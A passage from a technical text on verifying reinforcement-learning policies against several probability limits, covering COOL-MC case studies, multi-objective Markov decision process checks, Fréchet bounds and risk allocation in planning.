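Suppose the hospital tightens its limit to 0.025. Its verdict changes to "no", and so does the combined verdict, but the finance office's verdict stays the same. Nobody has to run Storm again, because the probability doesn't depend on the limit. The hospital only compares 0.029 with the new limit. It would need more digits if its limit were very close to the result. A published value of 0.029 could be rounded from anything between 0.0285 and 0.0295, so it can't show whether the policy meets a limit of 0.029.

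The hospital's limit would still be reasonable despite the failure. Gross also analysed the full model and found that an optimal policy runs out of stock with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The hospital could ask for a better policy, but the new policy would need a new check against the finance office's limit.

Whether the policy meets a limit also depends on the period. Gross computed both probabilities for periods of 150 to 400 steps. Each additional 25 steps raised the probability of a stockout by about 11% on average, and that of a full store by about 10%. At that rate, the probability of a stockout at 225 steps would be about 0.032, which exceeds the hospital's original limit. The probability of a full store would be just under 0.012, still well within the finance office's limit. The parties can use different periods without affecting each other's verdicts.

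The manager of the blood bank, as a third party, might later ask for some warning before the stock runs out. Gross computed a probability of 0.015 that stock stays at 5 units or more until the step at which it reaches zero, so about half of all stockouts come without a low-stock period first. The policy would pass a limit of 0.02 on such sudden stockouts, and adding this limit would not change the first two verdicts. A requirement on the chance of avoiding both a stockout and a full store in the same 100 days is a joint constraint, and none of these values determines that chance.

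Each party also has to check that the formal condition matches its concern. In this model, "empty" means that the total stock is zero, and the day's order arrives in the same step in which demand reduces the stock. If demand exceeds the stock while an order is on its way, some patients go without platelets. But the order arrives before the model records the new stock level, so the day doesn't count as a stockout. The value of 0.029 therefore does not bound the risk of unmet demand, and a hospital that wants to limit that risk needs a different condition.

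### Building the chain once or several times

COOL-MC builds a new chain for each property, so checking two limits on the same policy means querying the network twice in many of the same states. Building the chain usually takes longer than checking it. For a policy that avoids obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid, Gross and colleagues needed 3,106 seconds to build the chain and 226 to check it. They also checked two properties of a taxi policy. Building the 252-state chain took 4.8 seconds for one property and 4.5 for the other, and checking took almost no time.

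In another study with the tool, on a policy that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, reported the time for each of four checks:

| Event | Probability | States in chain | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 |
| A bridge reaches critical condition | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 |
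| The maintenance budget runs out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 56.6 |

The four checks took 134.3 seconds in total, and would have taken 56.6 seconds if run in parallel on four similar machines. These times are rough, since the budget check took 44.4 seconds when Gross ran it again in another experiment.

Sharing a chain would probably have saved more than half of the total. A bridge failure ends the run in this model, so the chain for the first check should already include every state that the other three need. For the platelet policy, a shared chain would have to continue past both the first stockout and the first full store, so it could be larger than either existing chain.

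The parties can share a chain without sharing their constraints. Whoever builds the chain can give each party a copy, and each party can mark the states that matter to it and run its own calculation. However, the chain reveals a lot about how the policy behaves, which the policy's owner may want to keep private.

### Checking again after the policy changes

Gross also tested smaller orders. The trained policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of its reachable states. Gross replaced each of these orders with an order of 6, rebuilt the chain and checked both properties again. The probability of a stockout was then 0.0287, below the limit of 0.03. The probability of a full store fell from 0.0105 to 0.0103, below the limit of 0.02. The original stockout probability is given only to three decimal places, as 0.029, so these figures don't show whether that risk rose or fell.

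The verdicts stayed the same, but the first two checks could not have guaranteed this because they were on a different chain. Any change to the policy voids all the earlier verdicts until someone repeats the checks or shows that the change doesn't affect the chain.

Other changes had much larger effects. When Gross removed the network's information about the freshest units, the probability of a stockout rose by about 1,050%, to roughly 0.33, while the probability of a full store fell by 3%. The policy would now fail the hospital's limit by a wide margin but still meet the finance office's.

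In the bridge study, Gross made the policy act as if it were always in the last four years of the plan. The probability of a bridge failure rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754, so the policy would now fail a 5% limit that it met before. The policy had learned to neglect maintenance towards the end of the plan, because failures after that point did not affect its score.

Retraining one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks left the results for the other 44 intact, but the platelet policy uses a single network for every order. Changing the order in one state can change which states come next, and therefore the probability of a stockout from the initial state. The results still hold if a change makes no difference in any reachable state. For example, the policy never orders certain quantities, so a rule that replaces one of those with another quantity leaves the chain unchanged. But checking whether a retrained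 network produces the same chain means querying it in every reachable state, which is most of the work of rebuilding the chain.

### A longer list of limits on a sepsis policy

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the tool to a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is based on about 17,000 intensive-care patient records. At each step, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluids and one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

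The chain has all 717 states of the full model because the policy can reach every one, but it has only 35,045 transitions, down from 112,821. Gross reports six probabilities for the trained policy. The limits in the table are again hypothetical.

| Event | Probability | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.8751 | at least 0.85 | passes |
| The patient dies | 0.1249 | at most 0.15 | passes |
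| The patient survives without either treatment | 0.2159 | at least 0.20 | passes |
| The patient at some point receives maximum fluids and no vasopressors | 0.5414 | at most 0.60 | passes |
| The patient at some point receives the maximum dose of both | 0.1029 | at most 0.10 | fails |
| The policy at some point relies most on the previous fluid dose | 1.0 | at most 0.50 | fails |

The policy fails the list as a whole but meets four of the limits, and whoever retrains it knows which two to work on. The first two rows are the same constraint because their two probabilities add up to 1, so one check would cover both. The survival probability cannot improve because it is already the highest any policy can achieve in this model.

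The last row concerns how the policy makes its decisions. Gross shuffled the values of one input at a time and observed how often the policy's choice changed, to find which input mattered most in each state. The fluid dose from the previous four hours mattered most in 93.4% of states, so the policy may be continuing or adjusting earlier treatment rather than responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, where earlier treatment and the patient's condition are closely related, but it could do harm where they are not. Someone who checks only survival would not discover this.

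Gross lists several reasons for caution. The patient records date from 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into a few hundred conditions loses clinical detail. The sepsis model's creators intend it for comparing algorithms and warn against using it to guide medical practice. The platelet model uses demand data from a single blood bank and cuts off demand at 20 units a day, which slightly distorts the risk of extreme days. The bridge model's deterioration rates are largely artificial.

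### When the checks are statistical

Some chains are too large to check exactly. On a 12-by-12 version of the obstacle grid, Gross and colleagues built a chain of almost 3 million states, but the check then failed. Statistical model checking avoids building the chain by simulating many random runs and counting how often the event occurs.

The result then has some chance of being wrong, and, as with unreliable solvers, these chances can add up across checks. If each of twenty checks is wrong with probability at most 0.001, all twenty are correct with probability at least 0.98, even if their errors are related, for example because they share simulated runs. To keep the same overall guarantee with 100 checks, the parties would have to lower the allowed error probability of each check to 0.0002. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of random samples, about 3.8 million runs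 are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.001 with a 0.001 chance of error. Reducing that chance to 0.0002 takes about 4.6 million runs, only 21% more. The calculation relies on each tool keeping to its stated error rate, but Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) found in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many tools are wrong more often than stated.

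## A server with two clients, when the policy is still being chosen

In the cases so far, the policy existed before the parties checked it. If the parties instead set their limits first and ask whether any policy could meet them all, separate checks are no longer enough. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a server with two clients. Each client wants a high probability that the server eventually answers all of that client's requests, but serving one client more reliably may mean serving the other less reliably.

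### Two limits that no single policy meets

Etessami and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a Markov decision process that has one decision and two targets. Suppose the decision is how the server divides its capacity, and reaching a target means one client gets all its answers.

| Action | Probability that client 1 gets all its answers | Probability that client 2 gets all its answers |
|---|---|---|
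| Favour client 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Favour client 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose each client requires a probability of at least 0.55. Each requirement can be met on its own, because favouring client 1 gives client 1 a probability of 0.6, and favouring client 2 gives client 2 a probability of 0.8. But no policy meets both. A policy may choose between the actions at random, so its two probabilities are weighted averages of the rows. The two probabilities in each row add up to at most 1, so the same is true for every policy, but meeting both requirements takes a total of at least 1.1.

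Choosing at random does help when the limits are lower. A policy that shares 80% of the time and favours client 2 the other 20% gives client 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and client 2 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. It meets limits of 0.4 for client 1 and 0.55 for client 2, while none of the three actions alone meets both.

Both clients got a yes because each answer was about a different policy. Once someone proposes a particular policy, two separate checks are enough again. For the 80/20 policy, with the original limits of 0.55, client 1 computes 0.4 and rejects the policy, while client 2 computes 0.56 and accepts it.

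Separate checks can settle some cases before anyone proposes a policy. If client 1 demanded 0.65, no policy could satisfy it, so none could satisfy both clients. If every policy meets one client's limit, the parties can ignore that limit. They can also take the best policy for client 1 and check it against client 2's limit. If it passes, they can use it, but if it fails, another policy might still satisfy both clients.

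### One linear program for all the limits

To find out whether one policy can meet all the limits, Etessami and colleagues first turn each property into a question about reaching a target:

1. They combine the model with an automaton for each property, so that each state also records the run's progress on every property.
2. For each set of properties, they find the states from which some policy can satisfy the whole set with probability 1.
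3. They add an end state for each set and let the policy move there from the states they have just found. A move to the end state for both clients counts towards both limits, and a move to the end state for client 1 counts only towards client 1's.

They then solve a linear program, which is a system of linear equations and inequalities, often with a linear quantity to maximize. The unknowns are the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. For every state except the end states, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals plus the probability of starting there. For every client, the expected number of arrivals in its end states must be at least that client's limit. Since a run can enter an end state only once, this expected number is also the probability of reaching one of them.

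In the example, let f₁, f₂ and s be the expected numbers of times that the policy favours client 1, favours client 2 and shares. The server makes one decision, so the conditions are

f₁ + f₂ + s = 1, 0.6f₁ + 0.5s ≥ 0.55 and 0.8f₂ + 0.5s ≥ 0.55.

No non-negative numbers satisfy all three. If client 1 lowers its limit to 0.4, then one solution is f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0.2 and s = 0.8. A solution also gives the policy, which takes each action in a state in proportion to how often it is expected to be used there.

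The unknowns are expected numbers of uses. Making the policy's choice probabilities the unknowns would make the problem nonlinear, because the probability of reaching a target after several decisions involves products of them. An expected number of uses can exceed 1. For example, if an action returns the server to the same state half the time, a policy that always takes that action in that state will take it 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times on average.

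*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) points to another method that tends to be faster in practice. It gives each client a weight and finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of probabilities, which is a problem with only one goal. With equal weights, the best policy in the example shares the server and reaches a sum of 1. Limits of 0.55 for both clients require a sum of at least 1.1, so the method stops and reports that they are impossible. Limits of 0.4 and 0.55 require only 0.95, so the method keeps the sharing policy and tries other weights. With all the weight on client 2, it finds the policy that favours client 2. A mixture of the two policies meets both limits, so the method stops.

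The parties can also use the weights to check a negative answer themselves. In *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) show how to provide a certificate with each answer. If the limits can be met, the certificate is the list of expected numbers. If they can't, it consists of the weights and one number per state, which together prove an upper bound on the weighted sum. Anyone with the model can check either certificate by substituting it into linear inequalities. This is useful because current tools for several objectives return inconsistent results on some models, according to *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (2025).

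### What the combined check costs

The method of Etessami and colleagues takes time polynomial in the size of the model. If every goal is already an end state, as in the three-action example, the time is also polynomial in the number of limits.

For other properties, the number of constraints matters much more, because one policy has to deal with all of them and the model must track them together. Suppose ten parties each set a property whose automaton has four states. Ten separate checks use models that are each up to 4 times the original size, or up to 40 times in total. The combined model can be up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 times the original size. Baier and colleagues found that their certificates also grow exponentially with the number of properties.

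Choosing a policy can take a lot of computation even with one party. For properties in linear temporal logic, Etessami and colleagues give a worst-case time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, whether there is one property or several. Checking the Markov chain that a fixed policy induces needs only singly exponential time.

These are worst cases, and current tools can handle models of moderate size. In *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that uses a single linear program to look for one policy that meets several constraints. An agent on a 128-by-128 grid had to satisfy a temporal formula with probability at least 0.5 and spend between 1% and 50% of its time in certain cells. The tool took 2.5 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the formula, and 107 to 883 seconds when it also had to maximize a long-run average reward.

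MULTIGAIN 2.0 accepts only one temporal formula per query, on the grounds that users can join several with "and". That works if every run must satisfy all of them. For the two clients, though, it would replace a minimum probability of 0.55 for each client with a stricter requirement on the probability that both get all their answers in the same run.

### Policies that need chance and memory

One model that Etessami and colleagues use works like a server that can keep serving client 1 or switch permanently to client 2. The policy must give each client at least a set probability of being served forever. If those minimums are 0.4 and 0.55, the server has to choose at random, and some combinations of minimums also require memory.

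A policy without memory must use the same probabilities at every opportunity to switch. If it never switches, client 2 gets nothing. If it switches with even a 1% probability each time, it will eventually switch, so client 1 has no chance of being served forever. A policy with memory can toss a coin at the first opportunity and stick to the result, which gives each client a probability of 0.5.

So a finding that the limits can be met may not help a developer who plans to train a network that looks only at the current state and always takes the highest-scoring action. The developer can add the relevant history to the state, but this makes the model larger. MULTIGAIN 2.0 can also search for policies that make no random choices and have finite memory, but this requires a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and which is generally harder to solve. A finding that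 the limits can't be met is more widely useful, since it covers every policy in that model, including a neural network of any size.

### Mapping the whole trade-off

Clients who learn that their limits can't all be met will want to know what they could have instead. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of query, two of which are achievability and numerical queries. An achievability query checks whether some policy meets all the limits. A numerical query finds the best value one objective can reach while the others stay within their limits. For example, if client 2 insists on 0.55, client 1 can get at most about 0.417, and if client 1 insists on 0.55, client 2 can get at most 0.25.

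The answer to a Pareto query is the whole Pareto curve, the set of achievable combinations that no policy can improve for one client without making them worse for another. In the example, the curve is made of two line segments, one from (0, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from there to (0.6, 0), so three corners describe it completely. But Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states and only two targets where the curve has n^Ω(log n) corners. This grows faster than any polynomial in n, so no method can list all the corners in polynomial time.

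An approximation takes much less computation. For any margin ε, Etessami and colleagues can compute a set of achievable combinations in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, for every achievable combination, this set contains one in which each client's probability is at most about 1% lower, in relative terms. That should be accurate enough for most negotiations.

### "Some policy" and "every policy"

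Let A be "client 1's probability is at least 0.55" and B be "client 2's probability is at least 0.55". A question about A and B can combine "some" or "every" with "and" or "or", and the combination determines whether the question splits into separate checks.

| Question | Does it split? | In the three-action example |
|---|---|---|
| Does every policy meet A and B? | Yes: does every policy meet A, and does every policy meet B? | No |
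| Does some policy meet A or B? | Yes: does some policy meet A, or does some policy meet B? | Yes |
| Does some policy meet A and B? | No | No |
| Does every policy meet A or B? | No | No, since sharing gives both clients 0.5 |

Baier and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that the two questions that split need only methods for a single limit. A method for checking whether some policy meets both A and B can answer the other two, because every policy meets A or B exactly when no policy violates both.

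Claims about every policy matter to a manufacturer that does not know which policy its customers will install. Suppose it claims that every policy leaves client 1 or client 2 below 0.55. This is true in the example. But "every policy leaves client 1 below 0.55" is false, because the policy that favours client 1 gives it at least 0.55, and the same statement about client 2 is also false. Both separate checks fail although the combined claim holds, as with the vending machine that always delivered soda or beer.

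Longer combinations of "and" and "or" reduce to questions of the form "does some policy meet all of these limits?", possibly many of them. If each of ten parties accepts either of two limits, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one limit per party, and all of them may need to be checked.

Questions that do not split into separate checks can still help engineers verify a large system one component at a time. Suppose a filter passes requests to a server. One engineer shows that if the filter's input is well formed with probability at least 0.99, its output is well formed with probability at least 0.98. Another shows that if the server's input is well formed with probability at least 0.98, the server answers every request with probability at least 0.95. Etessami and colleagues give a rule that combines two such results into a guarantee for the whole system, so nobody has to model both components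 together. Each result has the form "every way of controlling the component violates the assumption or meets the guarantee", so each engineer must check the assumption and guarantee together, but only for one component.

### When the policy is fixed but the environment is not

The same distinction matters when the policy is fixed but the world model leaves some choices open, such as the timing of clients' requests. If every environment strategy must meet both limits A and B, each limit can be checked separately.

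Suppose a fixed server policy faces three possible traffic patterns. Under the first, client 1 misses an answer on 6% of days and client 2 never does. Under the second, client 2 misses one on 8% of days and client 1 never does. Under the third, each misses one on 5% of days. The limit is 7% for client 1 and 9% for client 2. Client 1's worst case is 6% and client 2's is 8%, so both checks pass. The policy therefore meets both limits under every pattern, even though the two worst cases come from different patterns.

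Adding the separate worst cases can mislead. Suppose the server's operator wants the expected number of clients who miss an answer each day to be at most 0.12. The separate worst cases add up to 0.14, but no pattern produces more than 0.10, so the policy meets the limit. Adding the two values gives the exact total on a single Markov chain, but only an upper bound on the worst total when choices are still open. Comparing the two clients under the same environment strategy also requires more than their separate worst cases.

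The same reasoning applies when the parties are unsure which of several world models is correct. With three parties and four models, a fixed policy needs twelve separate checks. Choosing one policy for all four models is harder because, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out, a policy may do well in one model and poorly in another. The choice then involves a trade-off between the models, like the one between the two clients.

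### Separate bounds for sepsis treatment

Gross also analysed the full sepsis model and found that the highest probability of survival any treatment policy could achieve is 0.8751, and the lowest probability of severe organ dysfunction is 0.4428. "Severe" means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure.

Suppose one doctor requires a survival probability of at least 0.87, and another requires a probability of severe organ dysfunction of at most 0.45. Each limit can be met alone, but one policy may not be able to meet both. The trained policy reaches the best possible survival probability, but Gross does not report its probability of severe organ dysfunction. One more check on the policy's Markov chain would compute that probability. If it were above 0.45, another policy might still meet both limits, and finding out would require a combined check.

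That check should be feasible. The model needs one extra bit to record whether the patient has already had severe organ dysfunction. This at most doubles its 717 states, so with 25 actions the linear program has up to about 36,000 unknowns for the actions.

Sometimes the separate bounds are enough to show that one policy can satisfy both doctors. Gross found that the probability of survival is at least 0.633 under every policy. If the first doctor required only 0.63, every policy would meet that limit, so the one with the lowest probability of severe organ dysfunction would satisfy both doctors.

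Separate bounds can also prove that limits conflict. Gross reports that the lowest possible probability of dying without ever having severe organ dysfunction is 0.0504, and the highest possible probability of surviving without it is 0.4667. Suppose every patient in the model eventually survives or dies. If a policy keeps the probability of severe organ dysfunction at 0.4428, the probability of never having it is 0.5572. Survival can account for at most 0.4667 of this, so death must account for at least 0.0905. No policy can therefore achieve both 0.4428 for severe organ dysfunction and 0.0504 for death without it, although each is achievable alone.

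## One probability limit for all constraints together in risk-bounded planning

When each party sets its own probability limit, the parties can check a fixed policy one limit at a time. A joint constraint sets a single minimum probability that several conditions all hold in the same run, and it does not split in this way. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, designed a planner that accepts such constraints. In one example, a small automated aircraft carrying a passenger in Massachusetts must start in Provincetown, spend 5 to 10 time units over a scenic region and land in Bedford, with less than a 1% chance of failing any of these. Its chance of entering a storm or any of several no-fly zones must also be at most 0.0001%.

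Suppose the passenger set the first limit and an aviation regulator set the second. Two people can check these limits separately, but checking each of the passenger's three conditions against 1% would not show that the first limit is met. The regulator's limit is also a joint constraint, because the aircraft must stay outside the forbidden areas at every time step.

### Bounds from separate values

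Let p₁, …, pₖ be the probabilities that a run breaks condition 1, …, condition k. They bound the chance of at least one failure from both sides:

- It is at most p₁ + … + pₖ, because this sum counts every run with a failure at least once. This is Boole's inequality.
- It is at least the largest of the pᵢ, because every run that breaks that condition has a failure.

The chance that a run meets every condition therefore lies between 1 − (p₁ + … + pₖ), or 0 if that is negative, and 1 minus the largest pᵢ. These are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is exact if no run breaks two conditions. The upper bound is exact if every run with a failure breaks the condition that fails most often. The individual pᵢ are compatible with either case, so they can't narrow the range.

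Gross used the Markov chains for the platelet policy to compute a probability of 0.029 of running out of stock within 100 days and 0.0105 of filling the store. The chance that at least one of these happens is between the larger value, 0.029, and the sum, 0.0395, so the chance of avoiding both is between 0.9605 and 0.971. The policy passes if the manager of the blood bank requires at least 0.95 and fails if the manager requires 0.98. A limit of 0.965 lies inside the range, so the two probabilities alone don't determine whether the policy passes.

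Multiplying the separate chances of success gives the joint chance only if the two failures are independent, and here both depend on the same orders and demand. Under independence, the joint chance would be 0.971 × 0.9895 ≈ 0.961, which fails the limit of 0.965. The separate chances of failure add up to 0.0395, and the limit allows 0.035, so the policy meets the limit only if both failures occur together in at least 0.0045 of runs. About 43% of the runs that fill the store would then also have a stockout, compared with 2.9% under independence. Such a strong association seems unlikely, so the policy probably fails, but the separate values don't prove it.

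The verifier could settle the question with one more query, by marking every state in which the store is empty or full and computing the probability of reaching any of them. The chain can stop at the first marked state, so it would need at most 5,115 states, the number in the smaller of Gross's two chains. The joint check should therefore take no more work than one of the separate checks, although someone has to know both conditions.

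The query's result and the two separate values together determine the joint distribution of the two failures. If the query returned 0.038, for example, the probability would be 0.0015 for both failures, 0.0275 for only a stockout, and 0.009 for only a full store.

### Dividing a risk budget

Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, describe a similar step for constraints on continuous quantities. If each condition has a number that is positive when a run breaks it, the run meets all the conditions exactly when the largest of these numbers is at most 0. This turns a joint constraint into a single one, but they warn that the single constraint may lose structure that made the original conditions easy to handle.

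The aircraft is an example of this. Wind spreads its position over a continuous range, which Ono and colleagues model with a normal distribution. The planner can compute the chance of crossing one straight boundary at one time step from a one-dimensional normal distribution. But the chance of meeting many conditions at once is an integral over many dimensions, which has no general formula, and computing such integrals is NP-hard according to Geng and Xie.

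Ono and colleagues avoid the integral by risk allocation, which works as follows:

1. The user sets the total risk allowed, Δ.
2. The planner gives each condition its own risk budget, so that the budgets add up to at most Δ.
3. It converts each budget into a safety margin. If the aircraft's position has standard deviation σ in the direction of a boundary, a budget of 1% means that the planned path must stay 2.33σ from that boundary, and a budget of 0.1% means 3.09σ.
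4. It looks for the combination of budgets and path that has the lowest cost and respects every margin.

By Boole's inequality, a plan that keeps each condition within its risk budget has a total risk of at most Δ. The choice of budgets affects how well the plan can meet its objective, such as minimizing path length. Ono and colleagues compare the planner to a racing driver who accepts at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where it shortens the path, and a wide one along the straights, where a narrow margin wouldn't shorten it.

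Parties can also use budgets to check a fixed policy against a joint limit. Suppose the manager allows a total risk of 0.04 and allocates 0.0292 to stockouts and 0.0108 to a full store. If Gross's rounded values are exact, the policy passes both checks and therefore meets the joint limit. With an even split of 0.02 each, the same policy would fail the stockout check because its stockout risk is 0.029.

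With a total risk budget of 0.035, meaning both constraints must hold with probability at least 0.965, no division of the budget works because covering the two risks takes at least 0.0395. The policy might still meet the joint limit if the two failures coincide often enough, so passing the separate checks is sufficient but not necessary for meeting that limit.

If the parties are willing to share their values, they can add those values and don't need budgets. Budgets help when the parties want to share only verdicts, or when the policy is still being chosen.

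Dividing a risk budget among conditions can waste some of it, depending on how the failures overlap. If no two failures can occur in the same run, nothing is wasted. If N conditions always fail together and split a budget of Δ evenly, the true risk is only Δ/N. For independent conditions and a budget of 1%, Ono and colleagues put the true risk at about 0.99%. They expect most practical problems to be closer to the case with no overlap, because hitting an obstacle at one moment does not usually mean hitting others at other moments.

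An obstacle adds another approximation. To be outside a rectangle, the aircraft has to be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. The planner selects one side for each time step and requires the aircraft to be on that side with high enough probability. This requirement is again sufficient but not necessary, because the aircraft might be safe on the left in some runs and above the rectangle in others. In Ono and colleagues' tests, computation time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, but it stayed in the same order of magnitude with extra waypoints, which add only "and" conditions.

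### Cost and unused risk in the planner's tests

Ono and colleagues used a simple problem to compare ways of handling the joint limit. A vehicle has ten time steps to travel from one corner of a unit square to the opposite corner, past a rectangular obstacle with edges of length 0.6. The chance of hitting the obstacle must be at most 1%. They placed the obstacle at random 100 times and estimated each plan's true risk from a million simulated runs. The table gives averages. The cost measures how hard the vehicle has to accelerate.

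| Method | Seconds | Chance of failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized budgets, correcting deviations during the run | 54.8 | 0.96% | 0.666 |
| Optimized budgets, no corrections | 25.0 | 0.95% | 0.672 |
| Equal budgets | 0.42 | 0.022% | 0.726 |
| Planning against 100 sampled disturbances | 41.7 | 12.4% | 0.635 |

With equal budgets, the plans used only about 2% of the allowed risk. An even split gives as much budget to steps where the vehicle is far from the obstacle as to steps where it is close. Optimizing the budgets used almost all the allowed risk and reduced the cost by about 8%, but took 60 to 130 times as long. The sampling method had the lowest cost only because its plans broke the limit. A hundred samples are too few to measure a 1% risk, and the computer ran out of memory with 1,000.

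In a second test, the vehicle had to pass two waypoints and several obstacles. An earlier planner that ignored uncertainty produced a path with a 94.1% chance of hitting an obstacle. The new planner was given limits of 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% on that probability, and the estimated risks were 9.53%, 0.0964% and 0.00095%. The 0.00095% estimate corresponds to 95 failures in ten million simulated runs, when the limit allows 100. Chance alone could easily shift that count by ten, so the simulation can't confirm that the plan meets the limit, and the evidence for that is the proof by Boole's inequality.

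The proof covers only the positions at each time step. In this test, the planned path appears to cut across an obstacle between two steps. Ono and colleagues suggest tightening the constraints to prevent this.

Lowering the risk limit can raise a plan's cost by a lot or very little. In an indoor test, a 10% limit let the vehicle take a narrow passage at a cost of 1.21. A 1% limit forced a detour and raised the cost to 3.64, but a 0.1% limit raised it only to 3.84.

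Ono and colleagues also tried replacing the limit with a penalty for each step spent inside the obstacle. The probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% with a penalty of 10, and from 0.9% to about 12% with a penalty of 100, depending on where the obstacle was. Even a large penalty therefore does not reliably limit the probability of failure.

### Dividing the budget again during the run

The planner sets the budgets before the vehicle sets off. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) describes a controller that divides the risk again while the vehicle is moving. At each sampling instant, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead from the current state and applies only the first control input. It solves for the budgets each time it plans, so a vehicle that has just passed an obstacle can use the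 risk budget elsewhere.

The controller also chooses how strongly to correct deviations. Stronger corrections can reduce the spread of future positions, which shrinks the safety margins. But each margin is the product of this spread and a function of the budget, so choosing the corrections and budgets together makes the problem nonconvex, and a solver may get stuck at a poor solution. Some earlier methods adjusted the budgets and corrections in turn, with no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. Barbosa and Löfberg instead prepare a list of correction rules in advance and let the solver pick one. They also approximate the margin formula with functions that standard solvers can handle efficiently.

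In this formulation, the joint limit covers the steps in one planning horizon. A plan could use the entire risk budget on its first step, and the next plan would start with a full budget. A 1% limit on every horizon therefore does not by itself guarantee a 1% limit on the whole journey. Guaranteeing that requires a check of the complete controller, or a rule that carries the remaining budget over from one plan to the next.

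### Avoiding every bad state and reaching every goal

One query can cover any number of conditions of the form "never enter this state", as with the empty and the full store. The verifier does not need to record which conditions a run has met, because the run has met all of them until the first failure, and nothing after that affects the result.

Goals are different. Suppose the office robot must visit both offices and the break-room by the end of the day, with a probability of at least 0.95 of visiting all three. Its chance of success from the corridor depends on which rooms it has already visited, so the verifier has to add a record of visited rooms to each state. Three rooms allow 2³ = 8 records, and k goals allow 2ᵏ, so the chain can grow to 2ᵏ times its original size. With ten goals, a chain of 5,000 states could grow to 5.12 million.

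The growth is often smaller. If the robot always visits the rooms in the same order, only k + 1 records are possible for k goals. And if the policy uses a list of visited rooms to decide where to go next, the original chain already contains the record.

If the policy doesn't use such a record, the verifier can also avoid the larger chain by asking about missed goals. Missing both of two rooms means avoiding every state in either room, which is a single query on the original chain. For two rooms, the probability of reaching both is

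1 − P(misses A) − P(misses B) + P(misses both).

If the robot misses each room with probability 0.04 and misses both with probability 0.03, it reaches both with probability 0.95. With k goals, this method takes 2ᵏ − 1 queries, one for each non-empty set of goals. The total time still grows exponentially, but the queries can run in parallel and none needs a larger chain. But adding and subtracting so many values can magnify rounding errors.

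### General temporal formulas

Some conditions, such as "after each meeting, return to office 1 before going to the break-room", need a longer record than "visited" or "not visited". For these, the standard method gives each formula a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each label it reads, so the chain's probabilities carry over unchanged. The Büchi automata used for ordinary linear-time checks may have several possible next states. The right one can depend on what happens later in the run, and the world model gives no probabilities for choosing among them. To express every formula, a deterministic automaton needs a more complex rule for accepting infinite runs than a Büchi automaton has.

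The check of a joint constraint then has four steps:

1. The verifier translates each party's formula into a deterministic automaton.
2. It runs all the automata alongside the chain. Each state of this product consists of a state of the chain and a state of every automaton.
3. It finds the groups of states that a run can never leave and in which it keeps returning to every state. In a finite chain, a run enters one of these groups with probability 1.
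4. It marks the groups in which every automaton accepts, and computes the probability of reaching a marked group.

The sizes of the automata multiply, as they do in the search for a policy that meets several limits. If the chain has N states and the automata have n₁, …, nₖ states, the product has up to N · n₁ · … · nₖ states, while separate checks use at most N · (n₁ + … + nₖ) states in total. The record of visited rooms is the special case in which each automaton has two states.

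These are upper limits, because the verifier builds only the combinations the policy can reach. It can also stop following a run once one formula has permanently failed.

### Joint and separate limits on long-run averages

Some parties care about a long-run average, such as a server's average speed. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) compares two ways of setting limits on several such averages. A joint limit requires all the averages to reach their thresholds in the same run with a given probability. Separate limits give each average its own probability of reaching its threshold. In one example, a download service promises at least 0.8 megabits per second on 60% of free connections and at least 5 on 95% of premium ones. These promises need separate limits because the percentages differ.

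If the policy is fixed and has finite memory, checking a joint limit is hardly more work than checking separate ones. Within each group of states that a run never leaves once it enters, almost every run has the same long-run averages. The verifier computes these averages for each group and the probability of ending up there. Each party then adds up the probabilities of the groups that meet its own threshold, while a joint limit requires adding up the probabilities of the groups that meet every threshold. Unlike the robot's goals, the averages require no record of earlier events, because a finite beginning doesn't affect a long-run average.

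When the parties are looking for a policy, the joint limit is the easier one for the known methods:

| Limits that the policy must meet | Time that is known to be enough | Proven hardness |
|---|---|---|
| One joint limit | Polynomial in the size of the model and the number of averages | None |
| Separate limits | Polynomial in the size of the model, exponential in the number of averages | None |
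| A joint limit and separate limits | Polynomial in the size of the model, exponential in the number of averages | NP-hard |

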